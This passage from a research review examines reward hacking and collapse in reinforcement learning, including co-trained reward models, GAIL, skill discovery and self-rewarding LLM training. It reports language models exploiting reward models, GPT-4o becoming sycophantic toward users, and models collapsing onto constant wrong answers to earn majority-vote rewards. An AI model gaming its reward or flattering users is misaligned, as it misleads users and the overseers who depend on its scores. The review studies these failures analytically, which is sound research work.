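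After each policy step, Cooper updates the reward model on pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution. For the correct one, it picks a solution by the current policy that is accepted by Math-Verify, a rule-based program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference. In a preliminary test, 345 of the 360 solutions Math-Verify accepted were correct (96%), so the solutions it accepts are reliable positive examples. However, it also rejected 204 of the 549 correct solutions, mostly because it could not handle the way they stated their answers. These made up 28% of all the solutions it rejected, so its rejections would make poor negative examples.

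Cooper makes its negative examples by having a copy of the starting model rewrite the correct solution so that the reasoning goes wrong. Math-Verify then checks that the result no longer matches the reference. If it still matches, the copy tries again, and Cooper skips any problem for which it finds no valid pair. Cooper then updates the reward model with the same loss used for human comparisons, treating the correct solution as the preferred one.

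With the same reward model held fixed, accuracy on MATH500, a benchmark of mathematics problems with known answers, fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while the average training reward jumped to nearly 1.0. Accuracy ended at 29.7%, below the model's starting 54.6%. With Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%. For a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, average accuracy over five benchmarks fell from 38.5% to 24.8% with the fixed reward model and rose to 42.7% with Cooper.

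Hong and colleagues present the moderate reward as a sign that the policy was not exploiting the reward model, but the reward alone is weak evidence of this. Comparisons do not determine the overall level of the scores, so an average of 0.5 gives little information about which solutions rank higher. A reward model that had adapted to the policy's faults could also give a reward of 0.5.

The updated reward model's accuracy on VerifyBench, a fixed collection of solutions with known labels, stayed near 89.7% throughout training. The static reward model had scored 89.4%, and the policy still exploited it. VerifyBench tests the reward model on other models' solutions, so it can reveal general damage from the updates but not whether the reward model judges the current policy's solutions correctly.

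MATH500 accuracy is much better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the reward model's scores. It establishes that co-training prevented the collapse, but gives less support to the claim that co-training beats simpler methods. A policy trained on Math-Verify's outputs alone, with no reward model to exploit, reached 57.55%, half a percentage point below Cooper. The paper gives no spread across training runs, so that difference may be chance. When Hong and colleagues rounded Cooper's reward scores to 0 or 1, to match Math-Verify's outputs, MATH500 accuracy was 57.15%, slightly below training on Math-Verify alone, although the average over five benchmarks remained slightly higher.

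It is also unclear how Cooper prevents reward hacking. Its negative examples are good solutions altered to be wrong, and they need not resemble the outputs that fooled the static model. The updates may have made the reward model more accurate on such outputs, or they may have changed it often enough that no single exploit kept producing high rewards for long. Training a new policy against the final reward model, held fixed, would help distinguish these explanations. If accuracy then collapsed, the protection would have come from the repeated changes to the reward model.

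### Real videos as a reference

Video generation has no equivalent of Math-Verify, so *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses real videos instead. Its generator, Wan2.1 with 1.3 billion parameters, starts from random noise and removes it in steps, working on a compressed form of the video called a *latent*. Turning latents into frames takes a lot of computation, so the reward model scores the noisy latents directly. This makes exploitation easier, because the generator can raise its score through small changes to continuous numbers that nobody looks at.

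Training against a fixed reward model failed quickly. With no other constraint, the videos blurred by step 15 and collapsed by step 100. Adding a loss that kept training the generator on real videos only slowed the decline. Over 1,000 steps, the average reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while a measure of motion in the videos fell from 68 to 28. Generated videos outscored real ones by 0.67 to 0.55 at the start and by 0.78 to 0.54 at the end, so the gap doubled.

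CoRe updates the scoring part of the reward model 5 to 10 times for every generator step, each time on newly generated videos. Every prompt comes with a preferred real video x⁺ and a less preferred one x⁻. With g for the generated video and s for the score, the reward model minimises

−log σ(s(x⁺) − s(g)) − ½ log σ(s(x⁺) − s(x⁻)).

The first term trains the reward model to rank the preferred real video above the generated one. With that term alone, the reward model could succeed by spotting harmless quirks of the generator, and the generator would then learn to make videos that look more real but are no better. The second term also trains the reward model to distinguish good real videos from poor ones.

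The generator's reward loss pushes a generated video's score up only until it equals the score of the real video for the same prompt. On 44% of steps, the score had already reached that level, so the loss was zero. Another term, the *kernel anchor*, pulls the reward model's internal features for the generated video toward those for the real one. The generator also continues its ordinary training on real videos.

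With the fixed reward model, generated videos scored increasingly above real ones, whereas with CoRe the gap stayed near zero. But the generator is trained to keep that gap near zero, and a reward model that couldn't tell the videos apart would produce the same result. Su and colleagues report that their reward model separated real from generated videos only weakly, with scores near 0.55 for both.

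Their own comparison runs show how little such scores can reveal. In one set, they kept updating the reward model but gave the generator an absolute target of 0.9 and left out the kernel anchor. The scores never reached the target. The videos first showed more motion, then became almost still. The table gives results on VBench, an automatic benchmark of video quality, with the average taken over six of its measures.

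| Run | Step | Motion | Image quality | Subject consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained generator | 0 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 | 81.4 |
| Updated reward, absolute target | 300 | 89.7 | 63.8 | 95.6 | 83.6 |
| Updated reward, absolute target | 750 | 19.4 | 62.1 | 97.5 | 73.4 |
| CoRe, main results | 600 | 86.7 | 64.4 | 92.9 | 84.1 |
| CoRe, appendix, stronger anchor | 600 | 81.9 | 61.2 | 91.4 | 81.0 |
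| CoRe, appendix, weaker anchor | 600 | 84.7 | 61.5 | 91.2 | 81.4 |

The collapsed run has the highest subject consistency in the table because a video in which nothing moves is perfectly consistent. An outside measure can also mislead if it covers only one aspect of quality, and here the motion score was needed to expose the failure. Updating the reward model was not enough to prevent the collapse. The relative target stopped the loss of motion, and the kernel anchor added more motion, partly because the generator copied the camera and object movements of the real videos.

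It is less clear how much CoRe improves quality. Its average score is 84.1 in the paper's main ablation, but the appendix that lists all runs has none with those scores. The two appendix runs that use the kernel anchor average 81.0 and 81.4, no better than the pretrained generator, with more motion and worse image quality. In a separate comparison with other methods on the full VBench, CoRe has the best total, 84.9 against 84.0 for the pretrained generator. All these scores are automatic, and ratings by human viewers would be a stronger test.

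The runs were also short, with each variant training the generator for only 100 more steps after a shared warm-up. In that time the absolute target had already reduced motion to 57, compared with 69 for the relative target, so CoRe's design seems to help. It is still unclear whether the design stays stable over thousands of steps.

### Which outside information is enough?

Hong and colleagues conclude that reward hacking is a fundamental problem of static reward models. But updating the reward model does not always cure it, since the videos stopped moving while the reward model was still being refitted. Wang and colleagues count the mutual adaptation of policy and evaluator among the causes of reward hacking, because it can teach the policy to game the evaluator. The experiments are consistent with both views if the decisive factor is the outside information each update adds.

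Fresh human labels are the most flexible source because people can judge work that no program can check and recognize the agent's newest faults. They can also be inexpensive. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Speed is a more serious limit. Su and colleagues argue that new human labels could not keep up with a video generator whose output stops resembling the reward model's training data within a few hundred steps. People also make mistakes when judging. In most of the Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the program's labels or slightly worse, but in Qbert the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level, possibly because the short clips were confusing.

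Verifiers are fast, and the policy can't change their verdicts with persuasive text, but they are available only where someone can state what counts as correct. They can also be too strict, as Math-Verify was, or miss faults in the reasoning behind a correct answer. Cooper addresses the strictness by using the responses the verifier accepts to train a more tolerant reward model. But if a verifier is already good enough to serve as the reward, the learned model adds a risk of exploitation, and on MATH500 it brought at most a small gain.

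Real data can be used where fresh labels and verifiers are impractical, and the generator cannot change it. However, it provides only examples of good output, not a general standard for what is good. CoRe's first loss term ranks the preferred real video above the generated one even if the generated one is better, so the method suits a generator that is still worse than its data. CoRe's preference labels are also fixed, so they do not cover new kinds of fault that appear only in generated videos.

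### User feedback and the sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI changed the reward signals for GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and released a version that agreed with users too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

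The new version added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which provided fresh human feedback on the deployed model's own replies, roughly as in the loop described above. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. In OpenAI's early assessment, the combined changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and user feedback probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed to the sycophancy, although each looked beneficial on its own.

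Such a change can reverse a ranking without making any signal less accurate. Suppose a candid reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the candid reply wins by 7.4 to 5.8. At 50%, the flattering reply wins by 7.0 to 6.5, and it wins whenever the primary signal's weight is below about 57%. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights, but they fit its description of a primary signal that lost influence.

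OpenAI's checks before release failed for a related reason. It had tested the model on a small group of users, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and usage looked good. But some of this was the same kind of feedback that had gone into the reward, so a model trained to earn approval would do well on it whether or not its replies were better. Offline evaluations also looked good, but none of the deployment evaluations measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

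OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published a few days earlier, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A person who presses thumbs-up judges a single reply while reading it, but the intended objective may concern how the advice turns out weeks later. Collecting such ratings more often would have kept the reward current without correcting this error. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when user metrics look good.

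## Classifiers used as rewards in imitation and skill discovery

Some methods reward the agent using a classifier that learns to identify the source of a behaviour. Engineers keep training the classifier as the agent changes, as they do with an updated reward model. In imitation learning, the agent earns reward when the classifier mislabels its behaviour as an expert's, so the game between them is zero-sum. In skill discovery, the agent practises several behaviours and earns reward when the classifier correctly identifies which one it is performing, so both benefit from accurate classification.

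### Imitating an expert by fooling a classifier

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the method now known as GAIL. It needs recordings of an expert but no reward function. The classifier estimates the probability D(s, a) that action a in situation s came from the agent and not from the expert. Training alternates between improving D on samples from both and adjusting the policy to raise the reward

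r(s, a) = −log D(s, a).

Suppose an action makes up 40% of the expert's behaviour and 10% of the agent's. With equal amounts of data from each, the best classifier sets D to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2, so the reward for the action is 1.61. If the shares are reversed, D is 0.8 and the reward is 0.22. The agent therefore shifts toward actions that the expert takes more often than it does. Once the shares match, D is 0.5 and the reward for every action is log 2, or about 0.69.

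The reward for a given action changes during training by design. Against the best classifier, the average reward per step can't exceed 0.69, and it reaches that value only if the agent meets the same situations and takes the same actions as the expert, in the same proportions. If the designers want a faithful copy of the expert, an agent that fully satisfies this objective does what they intended.

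Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks and scored the imitating agents with each task's cost function, which the agents never received. On most of the harder tasks, GAIL reached at least 70% of expert performance at nearly every dataset size. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert every time, while an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly never passed 60%.

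The total reward is less trustworthy than the average because −log D is always positive, so every extra step increases the total. If the expert finishes a task in 10 steps, a perfect copy earns 6.9 in total, but an agent that loiters for 50 steps at 0.22 each earns 11. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) notes that the expert's behaviour need not be optimal under the classifier's reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) states that GAIL's reward can be used to match the expert's behaviour but may not correspond to any true reward.

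### Irrelevant details that give the agent away

With a limited number of demonstrations, a classifier can also tell expert from agent by details irrelevant to the task. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) explains why this gets worse as the agent improves. At first, the classifier can easily identify the agent by its clumsy movements. Once the agent moves like the expert, the classifier has to rely on other differences, such as the lighting or where objects stood at the start. The agent can't change these, so the reward stops guiding it.

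In one study, simulated robot arms learned from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. In a task that required lifting a red block, a version of GAIL scored about 165 out of a possible 200, but only about 30 after two irrelevant blocks were added to the scene. The classifier had memorised the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations. It classified those demonstrations as almost certainly the expert's, but classified 25 new human demonstrations as the agent's.

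In a further test, the agent's training episodes began with block positions copied from the demonstrations, so the classifier could no longer use the positions to distinguish the agent from the demonstrator. Performance improved greatly, which is strong evidence that the memorised positions had caused much of the failure.

Their remedy, TRAIL, tests the classifier on the first 10 frames of expert and agent episodes, before either has done much of the task. If the classifier can tell these frames apart, it must be using irrelevant details, so TRAIL reverses the classifier's training on those frames until it no longer can. TRAIL also restarts an agent's episode once the agent appears to be succeeding. This keeps successful behaviour rare in the agent's data, so the classifier can still use success to distinguish the expert from the agent.

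With the extra blocks, TRAIL scored about 180, but it scored only about 10 without random changes to the images, such as cropping and altered brightness. Early frames also can't show irrelevant differences that appear only later in an episode.

If the agent can control the irrelevant features, it may learn to reproduce them. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes how the policy can then settle in situations with no meaningful behaviour. CoRe's use of real videos carried a similar risk.

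### Success classifiers that learn from the agent's mistakes

Showing a robot the desired result is often easier than demonstrating how to achieve it. Engineers can collect images of finished tasks, train a classifier to separate them from images of random behaviour, and use its output as the reward. But random behaviour covers few of the situations that a trained agent can reach. Suppose an arm must push a cylinder onto a mark. Random motion seldom hides the cylinder from the camera, so the training set contains few images of a blocked view labelled as failures, and the classifier may accept such images as successes. The agent can then learn to block the view instead of moving the cylinder.

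Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, proposed VICE to deal with this kind of exploitation. In every round, VICE adds the current policy's own states to the classifier's negative examples, then trains the policy again. If D is now the estimated probability that a state is one of the success examples, the reward is

log D − log(1 − D).

If the agent keeps hiding the cylinder, the resulting images appear often among the negatives and never among the successes. D might fall to 0.02 for these images, which gives a reward of −3.9. Real successes also enter the negatives once the agent reaches them, but they remain among the positive examples. If they are equally common in both sets, D settles at 0.5 and the reward at 0, still far above the reward for hiding the cylinder. VICE therefore removes false positives without a person labeling them, provided that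 the examples cover the legitimate ways to succeed.

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a classifier trained once against random behaviour. A simulated four-legged robot, placed 3 metres from its goal, finished on average 2.71 metres away with the fixed classifier and 0.64 metres away with VICE. On a pushing task, the distances were 0.25 and 0.09. These distances are measured independently of the classifiers, so they show a real gain. On the four-legged robot, VICE also beat an agent trained on the true success signal, which finished 1.61 metres away. The true signal has no false positives, so VICE probably helped not only by removing false positives but also by giving more guidance before the robot reached the goal.

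This guidance disappears if the classifier becomes too accurate. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) points out that recognising a goal is easier than reaching it, especially early in training, so an accurate classifier may give almost no reward to anything the robot does. Engineers therefore have to limit its accuracy. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) adds outside information by having the robot ask a person whether selected states are successes.

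### Skills that only need to look different

Skill discovery has no expert and no examples of success. The designers want the agent to learn a varied set of behaviours that will be useful for later tasks. In *Diversity is All You Need* by Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), the method known as DIAYN gives the agent a randomly chosen skill number z at the start of each episode. A classifier q then tries to infer z from each state s the agent visits, and the reward is

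r = log q(z|s) − log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of choosing that skill. Both sides train to make the guess succeed. On average, the reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and states, which measures how much the state reveals about the skill.

With 8 equally likely skills, −log p(z) is log 8, or 2.08 nats. This is also the maximum reward per step, because log q can't exceed zero. The agent receives it when the classifier identifies the skill with certainty, and receives log(1/8) + log 8 = 0 when the classifier guesses at random. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) interprets the average reward as the logarithm of the effective number of skills, so by this measure a perfect score means eight distinct skills.

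But the skills don't need to differ much. A four-legged robot can stand still and bend one knee at a slightly different angle for each of eight skills. If the classifier can tell the angles apart, all eight postures earn the maximum reward. Walking in eight directions may score lower, because the paths all start at the same place and are hard to tell apart there. If the classifier gives the correct skill a probability of 0.9 on an average step, walking earns about 1.97.

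*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the additional terms in DIAYN's full objective. These terms reward varied actions and require the skill to be recognisable from the state, with the action adding no further information. Postures meet that requirement because joint angles are part of the state. *VendiRL* (2025) explains that successful classification requires skills to reach different regions of the feature space, and eight different knee angles also meet this requirement.

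Skill discovery need not produce only static postures. Eysenbach and colleagues obtained walking and jumping, and on some benchmarks one of the skills solved the task even though the agent never received the task's reward. Earlier work often restricted the classifier's input to the agent's horizontal position, which prevents it from distinguishing skills by posture but requires a person to choose what should vary.

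Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, tested what happens without such help. Two simulated robots ended their episodes closer to the starting state when trained with DIAYN or a related method, DADS, than when acting at random. In another test, a controller learned to jump over hurdles by choosing among 8 fixed skills. It cleared fewer hurdles the longer DIAYN or DADS had trained those skills. Park and colleagues attribute this to the objective favoring predictable, static skills. The hurdle result is more telling because it measures the skills' usefulness, not just movement, and shows that they got worse with further training.

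### Rewarding distance instead of recognition

The solution offered by Park and colleagues, called LSD, replaces the classifier with a learned map φ from states to points in a skill space. If z is now a direction in that space, the reward for moving from s to s′ is

(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y.

Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the difference between the final and initial points. The constraint prevents φ from magnifying a small change, so the agent can earn a large reward only by changing its state a lot. The table uses invented distances to compare the two objectives for eight directions of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle.

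| Behaviour across the eight skills | DIAYN, average per step | LSD, average total per episode |
|---|---|---|
| All stand in the same posture | 0 | 0 |
| Eight postures, each 0.1 units from the start | 2.08 | At most 0.1 |
| Walking 10 units in eight directions | 1.97 | 10 |
| All walk 10 units to the same place | 0 | 0 |

On a four-legged robot and a humanoid, LSD covered more ground than every method it was compared with, including methods restricted to position. In a simpler test, a point had to reach goals on a plane without further training. When the goals lay up to 80 units from the centre along each axis, a range extending far beyond the training area, LSD reached 92% of them and DIAYN reached 5%. A version of DIAYN given only position reached 15%, although it reached every nearby goal, so this test mainly measures how well skills extend to new distances.

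LSD measures distance by the numbers that describe a state, which works poorly for camera images. Two images can differ in thousands of pixels because the light changed, or look almost alike although the robot has moved. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) instead uses the minimum number of steps needed to get from one state to another. It keeps LSD's reward but lets φ change by at most 1 between states one step apart. Of the methods compared, only METRA learned locomotion from images for both a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Its skills also gave the best or nearly the best results on five later tasks.

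LSD can still collapse if the skill codes don't average to zero. Suppose each of 8 skills has a code with a 1 in its own position and 0s elsewhere. If every skill runs 10 units to the same place and φ records that distance in its first position, skill 1 earns 10 and the rest earn nothing. The average reward is therefore 1.25, even though all the skills behave the same way. Park, Choi and colleagues remove this reward by replacing each 0 with −1/7, so the other seven skills' losses cancel skill 1's gain.

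Rewarding distance can also keep an agent from learning other useful behaviour. With continuous codes, LSD mainly learned to travel as far as possible, and adding dimensions to the codes produced several skills that moved in the same direction. With 16 separate skills, it also learned to turn and flip, along with three static poses. METRA rewards reaching states that take many steps to reach, whether or not they are useful. A robot could get as much reward for wrecking a kitchen over 100 steps as for tidying it over the same number.

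Unwanted effects can persist even when designers specify what each skill should control. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) examines an earlier method that rewards the agent when chosen parts of the state reveal which skill is active, and penalises it when other parts do. It finds that this penalty does not explicitly minimise side effects. For example, if every skill knocks over the same vase, the broken vase reveals nothing about which skill was active, so the penalty is zero.

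### Why opposition and cooperation fail differently

GAIL and DIAYN both have a maximum average reward. In GAIL, the agent reaches it by matching the expert so closely that even the best classifier cannot tell them apart. In DIAYN, the agent needs only eight differences that the classifier can detect, and larger differences benefit neither the agent nor the classifier.

When adversarial training fails, it is usually because the classifier can distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrations too easily. In the block-lifting task, it learned to recognise irrelevant positions, so successful movements no longer earned a useful reward. This is objective drift, but it need not be reward hacking, because the agent's score can fall along with its performance. Engineers can detect the problem by testing the classifier on new demonstrations and reduce it by limiting which differences the classifier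 may use. Adversarial training helps when the agent finds behaviour that the classifier wrongly rewards, because the next update can turn that behaviour into a negative example, much as an opponent in competitive co-evolution exposes a weakness.

When the cooperative arrangement fails, the classifier can be entirely correct and the reward can be at its maximum. A newly trained classifier would also recognise the eight postures, so neither fresh data nor an ensemble would reveal a fault. A more accurate classifier would make the problem worse, because smaller differences could then earn the full reward. Engineers have to measure something else, such as distance travelled or performance on later tasks, and change what the objective rewards.

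In LSD and METRA, φ and the policy are both trained to increase the same reward, but a constraint limits how much φ can change between states. Without it, training could increase the reward indefinitely by scaling up φ while the robot stood still. The constraint ties the reward to real changes in the state or to the number of steps between states, neither of which the agent can redefine. This rewards movement, but it doesn't distinguish movements people would find useful from those they wouldn't.

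## Rewards that a model computes from its own answers

Imitation learning and skill discovery both use a separate network to score behaviour. Some methods for training language models instead compute the reward from the model's own answers. These methods need no correct answers, human ratings or checking program, so engineers can train on any collection of questions, even the test questions themselves. The questions are then the only part of the setup that training can't change, and in some systems the model writes those too.

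### Votes, confidence and self-grading

In TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model samples many answers to each question. Training treats the most frequent answer, called the *pseudo-label*, as correct. Each sample earns a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't. If seven of 16 samples give 12, five give 15 and four give 20, the samples that gave 12 earn the reward even if the right answer is 15.

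Other methods reward confidence. One penalises entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens (words or parts of words). Another rewards self-certainty, which *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) defines as the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the model's prediction. Self-certainty rises as the model concentrates probability on fewer tokens.

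A model can also judge its own answers. In self-rewarding language models, these judgements determine which answers training reinforces.

A model can get a perfect score under any of these rewards without being right, by giving the same answer every time, being certain of every token, or giving its own answers top marks. The rewards are useful only while agreement, confidence or high grades correlate with correctness, and training can break that correlation.

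### How agreement eliminates the other answers

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse a simplified version of this training on a single question. The model gives answer i with probability pᵢ, and the reward for that answer is the chance that another sample agrees with it, so Rᵢ = pᵢ. The average reward is S = Σ pᵢ², the chance that two samples agree. Under the natural policy gradient, a training rule that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, each answer's probability changes at the rate

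dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(pᵢ − S).

An answer therefore gains if its probability is above S and loses if it is below. Suppose the model's most probable answer is wrong and has a probability of 0.40, the right answer has 0.35, and a third answer has the remaining 0.25. Then S = 0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.0625 = 0.345.

| Answer | Probability | Probability − S | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong favourite | 0.40 | +0.055 | +0.022 |
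| Right answer | 0.35 | +0.005 | +0.002 |
| Third answer | 0.25 | −0.095 | −0.024 |

The right answer's probability rises slightly at first, while the third answer's falls. But S rises as the probabilities become more concentrated, and once the wrong favourite reaches about 0.42, S overtakes the right answer's probability, which then starts to fall too. In the end the model always gives the wrong answer, and the average reward has risen from 0.345 to 1 while accuracy has fallen from 35% to zero. If the favourite had been right, accuracy would have risen from 40% to 100% under the same equation.

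We cannot tell from the reward which of these is happening. S changes at the rate 2(Σ pᵢ³ − S²), which is twice the variance of the reward across samples and is therefore never negative. The average reward rises until the model has settled on one answer.

TTRL's majority vote puts the right answer at a greater disadvantage. With a very large group of samples, the vote almost always selects the model's most probable answer, which is wrong here. That answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the right answer's probability falls from the start, at a rate of 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14.

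### How much exploration prevents the collapse

Engineers can add a term that keeps the model trying several answers, which is known as exploration. A simple one pulls all n possible answers toward equal probability, with a strength c:

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(pᵢ − S) + c(1/n − pᵢ).

To find where this settles, suppose one answer has probability M and the others share the rest equally. Setting the rate to zero gives either M = 1/n, where all answers are equally likely, or

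c = n/(n − 1) · M(1 − M).

The right-hand side equals 1/n when M is 1/n, and it reaches its maximum of n/(4(n − 1)) when M is 1/2. Hwang and Hwang prove that these two values of c separate three kinds of outcome:

- Below 1/n, the model commits to its initial favourite, from almost every starting point.
- Above n/(4(n − 1)), the model spreads out until all answers are equally likely.
- Between them, the starting probabilities decide.

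With ten possible answers, the boundaries are 0.1 and about 0.28. At c = 0.05, the initial favourite ends with a probability of about 0.95. At c = 0.2, the outcome depends on the favourite's starting probability. If the other nine answers are equally likely, a favourite that starts below about 0.24 loses its lead, while one that starts higher ends at about 0.76. Preventing a collapse therefore takes less exploration early in training than later.

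In the example with three answers, c = 0.1 leaves the wrong favourite with a probability of about 0.93 and the right answer with less than 0.04. At c = 0.4, each answer has a probability of one third, so neither setting makes the right answer the favourite. Hwang and Hwang show that, for a single question, exploration that treats all answers alike preserves their order by probability. Such exploration can keep the right answer among the samples, but something else, such as a verifier, has to identify it.

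They tested exploration in TTRL with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on 128 MATH500 problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. Each update used eight samples per problem. To encourage exploration, they gave rare answers a bonus equal to the negative logarithm of the answer's share of the samples.

The theory predicts how heavily this bonus must be weighted. Near collapse, a typical group that still provides a learning signal has seven samples that agree and one that doesn't. The sample that disagrees gets a bonus of log 8, and the others get log(8/7), so the difference is log 7, or about 1.95. The majority answer gets a reward of 1, so the bonus needs a weight above 1/1.95, or about 0.514, to outweigh it.

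In each of six runs with the bonus at a weight of 0.6, at most 1.9% of the problems that Hwang and Hwang could assess had collapsed onto one answer at step 200. Without the bonus, 66% to 79% had. But all five runs collapsed when Hwang and Hwang added the bonus, at the same weight, after GRPO had divided the rewards by their standard deviation. In a group split seven to one, that deviation is about 0.33, so the division triples the effect of the reward but leaves the bonus unchanged.

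| Percentage of problems | Before training | TTRL | TTRL with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on a single sample (pass@1) | 35.4 | 48.1 | 36.5 |
| At least one of 32 samples right (pass@32) | – | 56.1 | 71.0 |
| Right when a separate reward model picks from 32 | 60.3 | 52.6 | 56.9 |

The bonus kept more right answers available but removed almost all the gain on single samples. In the last row, the untrained model did better than either trained one, so anyone with a good way of choosing among answers would have been better off without the training on these problems. The selection of problems makes this a hard test for TTRL, because the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them, which left less room for improvement than usual.

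### Early gains and later collapse

Majority voting can work well for a while on ordinary problem sets. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of mathematics problems, using the most common of its 32 answers to each problem as the label. They tested it on competition problems outside the training sets. Peak accuracy was about double the original model's for all three collections, and for two of them it essentially matched the best results of training with correct answers.

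The third collection, DAPO, has about 17,000 harder problems. Accuracy on the held-out tests rose for the first 400 to 600 steps, reaching about 75% of what training with correct answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed. At the same point, the reward and the KL divergence from the original model rose sharply. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every question with a string of incoherent tokens followed by a final answer of 1. A similar decline appeared on an easier collection after more than two passes through it.

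This collapse goes further than the single-question equation predicts. If the model settled on the answer it initially gave most often for each question, accuracy would end up at the share of questions for which that answer was right. But all the questions share one set of network weights, so the model can also learn to give the same answer to every question. Both outcomes earn the maximum reward, and Shafayat and colleagues argue that the model learns to give the constant answer when that is easier than learning the mathematics.

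Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, give an example of a final answer that contradicts the model's reasoning. A model trained by majority vote is asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a nested fraction. It correctly simplifies the fraction to 109/33 and adds the numbers to get 142, but then gives 0 as its final answer. The vote counts only final answers, so the contradiction doesn't affect the reward. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, likewise warn that a model can earn a majority-vote reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem.

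Training can also stall without such an obvious breakdown. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tracked the majority ratio, the share of samples that give the most common answer, while training Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. With majority-vote labels, the ratio rose much faster than with correct ones and soon reached its limit, and accuracy stopped improving at around step 125. In their main results, TTRL raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%, while training with correct answers reached 62.7%. The 62.7% is a ceiling rather than a fair comparison, because that model trained on the test answers.

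The danger also depends on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports that, over long training, self-certainty failed on every model tested, and majority voting failed on all but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already specialised in mathematics. Under self-certainty, that model collapsed after about 200 steps. A model trained on science questions with majority voting showed the familiar jump in reward followed by worse performance.

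### Why wrong votes can still help

Part of the early gain arises because a majority vote is usually more accurate than a single sample. If a model's most common answer is right on 70% of questions but its individual samples are right only 50% of the time, training it to always give its most common answer raises its accuracy to 70%. According to *SeRL* (2025), one purpose of the majority-vote reward is to make a single reply as accurate as a vote.

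This can't explain all of the gain, because the model's favourite answers also become more accurate. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites results from the original TTRL work in which the majority answer from 64 samples was right on 66.4% of MATH500 problems before training and 85.2% after it. After training, even single answers were more accurate on average than the original majority answers. Training on some questions must therefore have improved the answers to others.

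Wilson and colleagues explain this by the way an update combines many questions. They computed the change to the network's weights twice from the same sampled answers, once with majority-vote labels and once with correct ones. Across five models, the two average updates pointed in the same direction, within measurement error. At practical batch sizes, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In one batch, 76 questions had wrong majority labels, but a small step along the combined update would still have made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

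Label errors do little damage if they are unrelated. Making a batch four times larger quadruples the part of the update that all questions share, but only doubles the sum of unrelated errors. If each label has an independent chance ε of being flipped, the expected update keeps its direction and shrinks to 1 − 2ε of its size, so with 20% of labels flipped, training would still move in the right direction at 60% of the speed.

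Wilson and colleagues flipped about 20% of the labels in two ways to show that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. Random flips left the direction of the expected update unchanged. When they flipped the labels of the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 unrelated. When they flipped 31% of the labels this way, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one. Majority-vote errors behaved like the random flips.

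Rewards for confidence did worse on this measure because a preference for confident answers affects every question similarly. After adjustment for answer length, the self-certainty reward had a cosine of about 0.97 on one Qwen model, but only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models.

The same training improved the model's answers to problems it had not trained on. Before training, the model's most common answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH500 problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the most common answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

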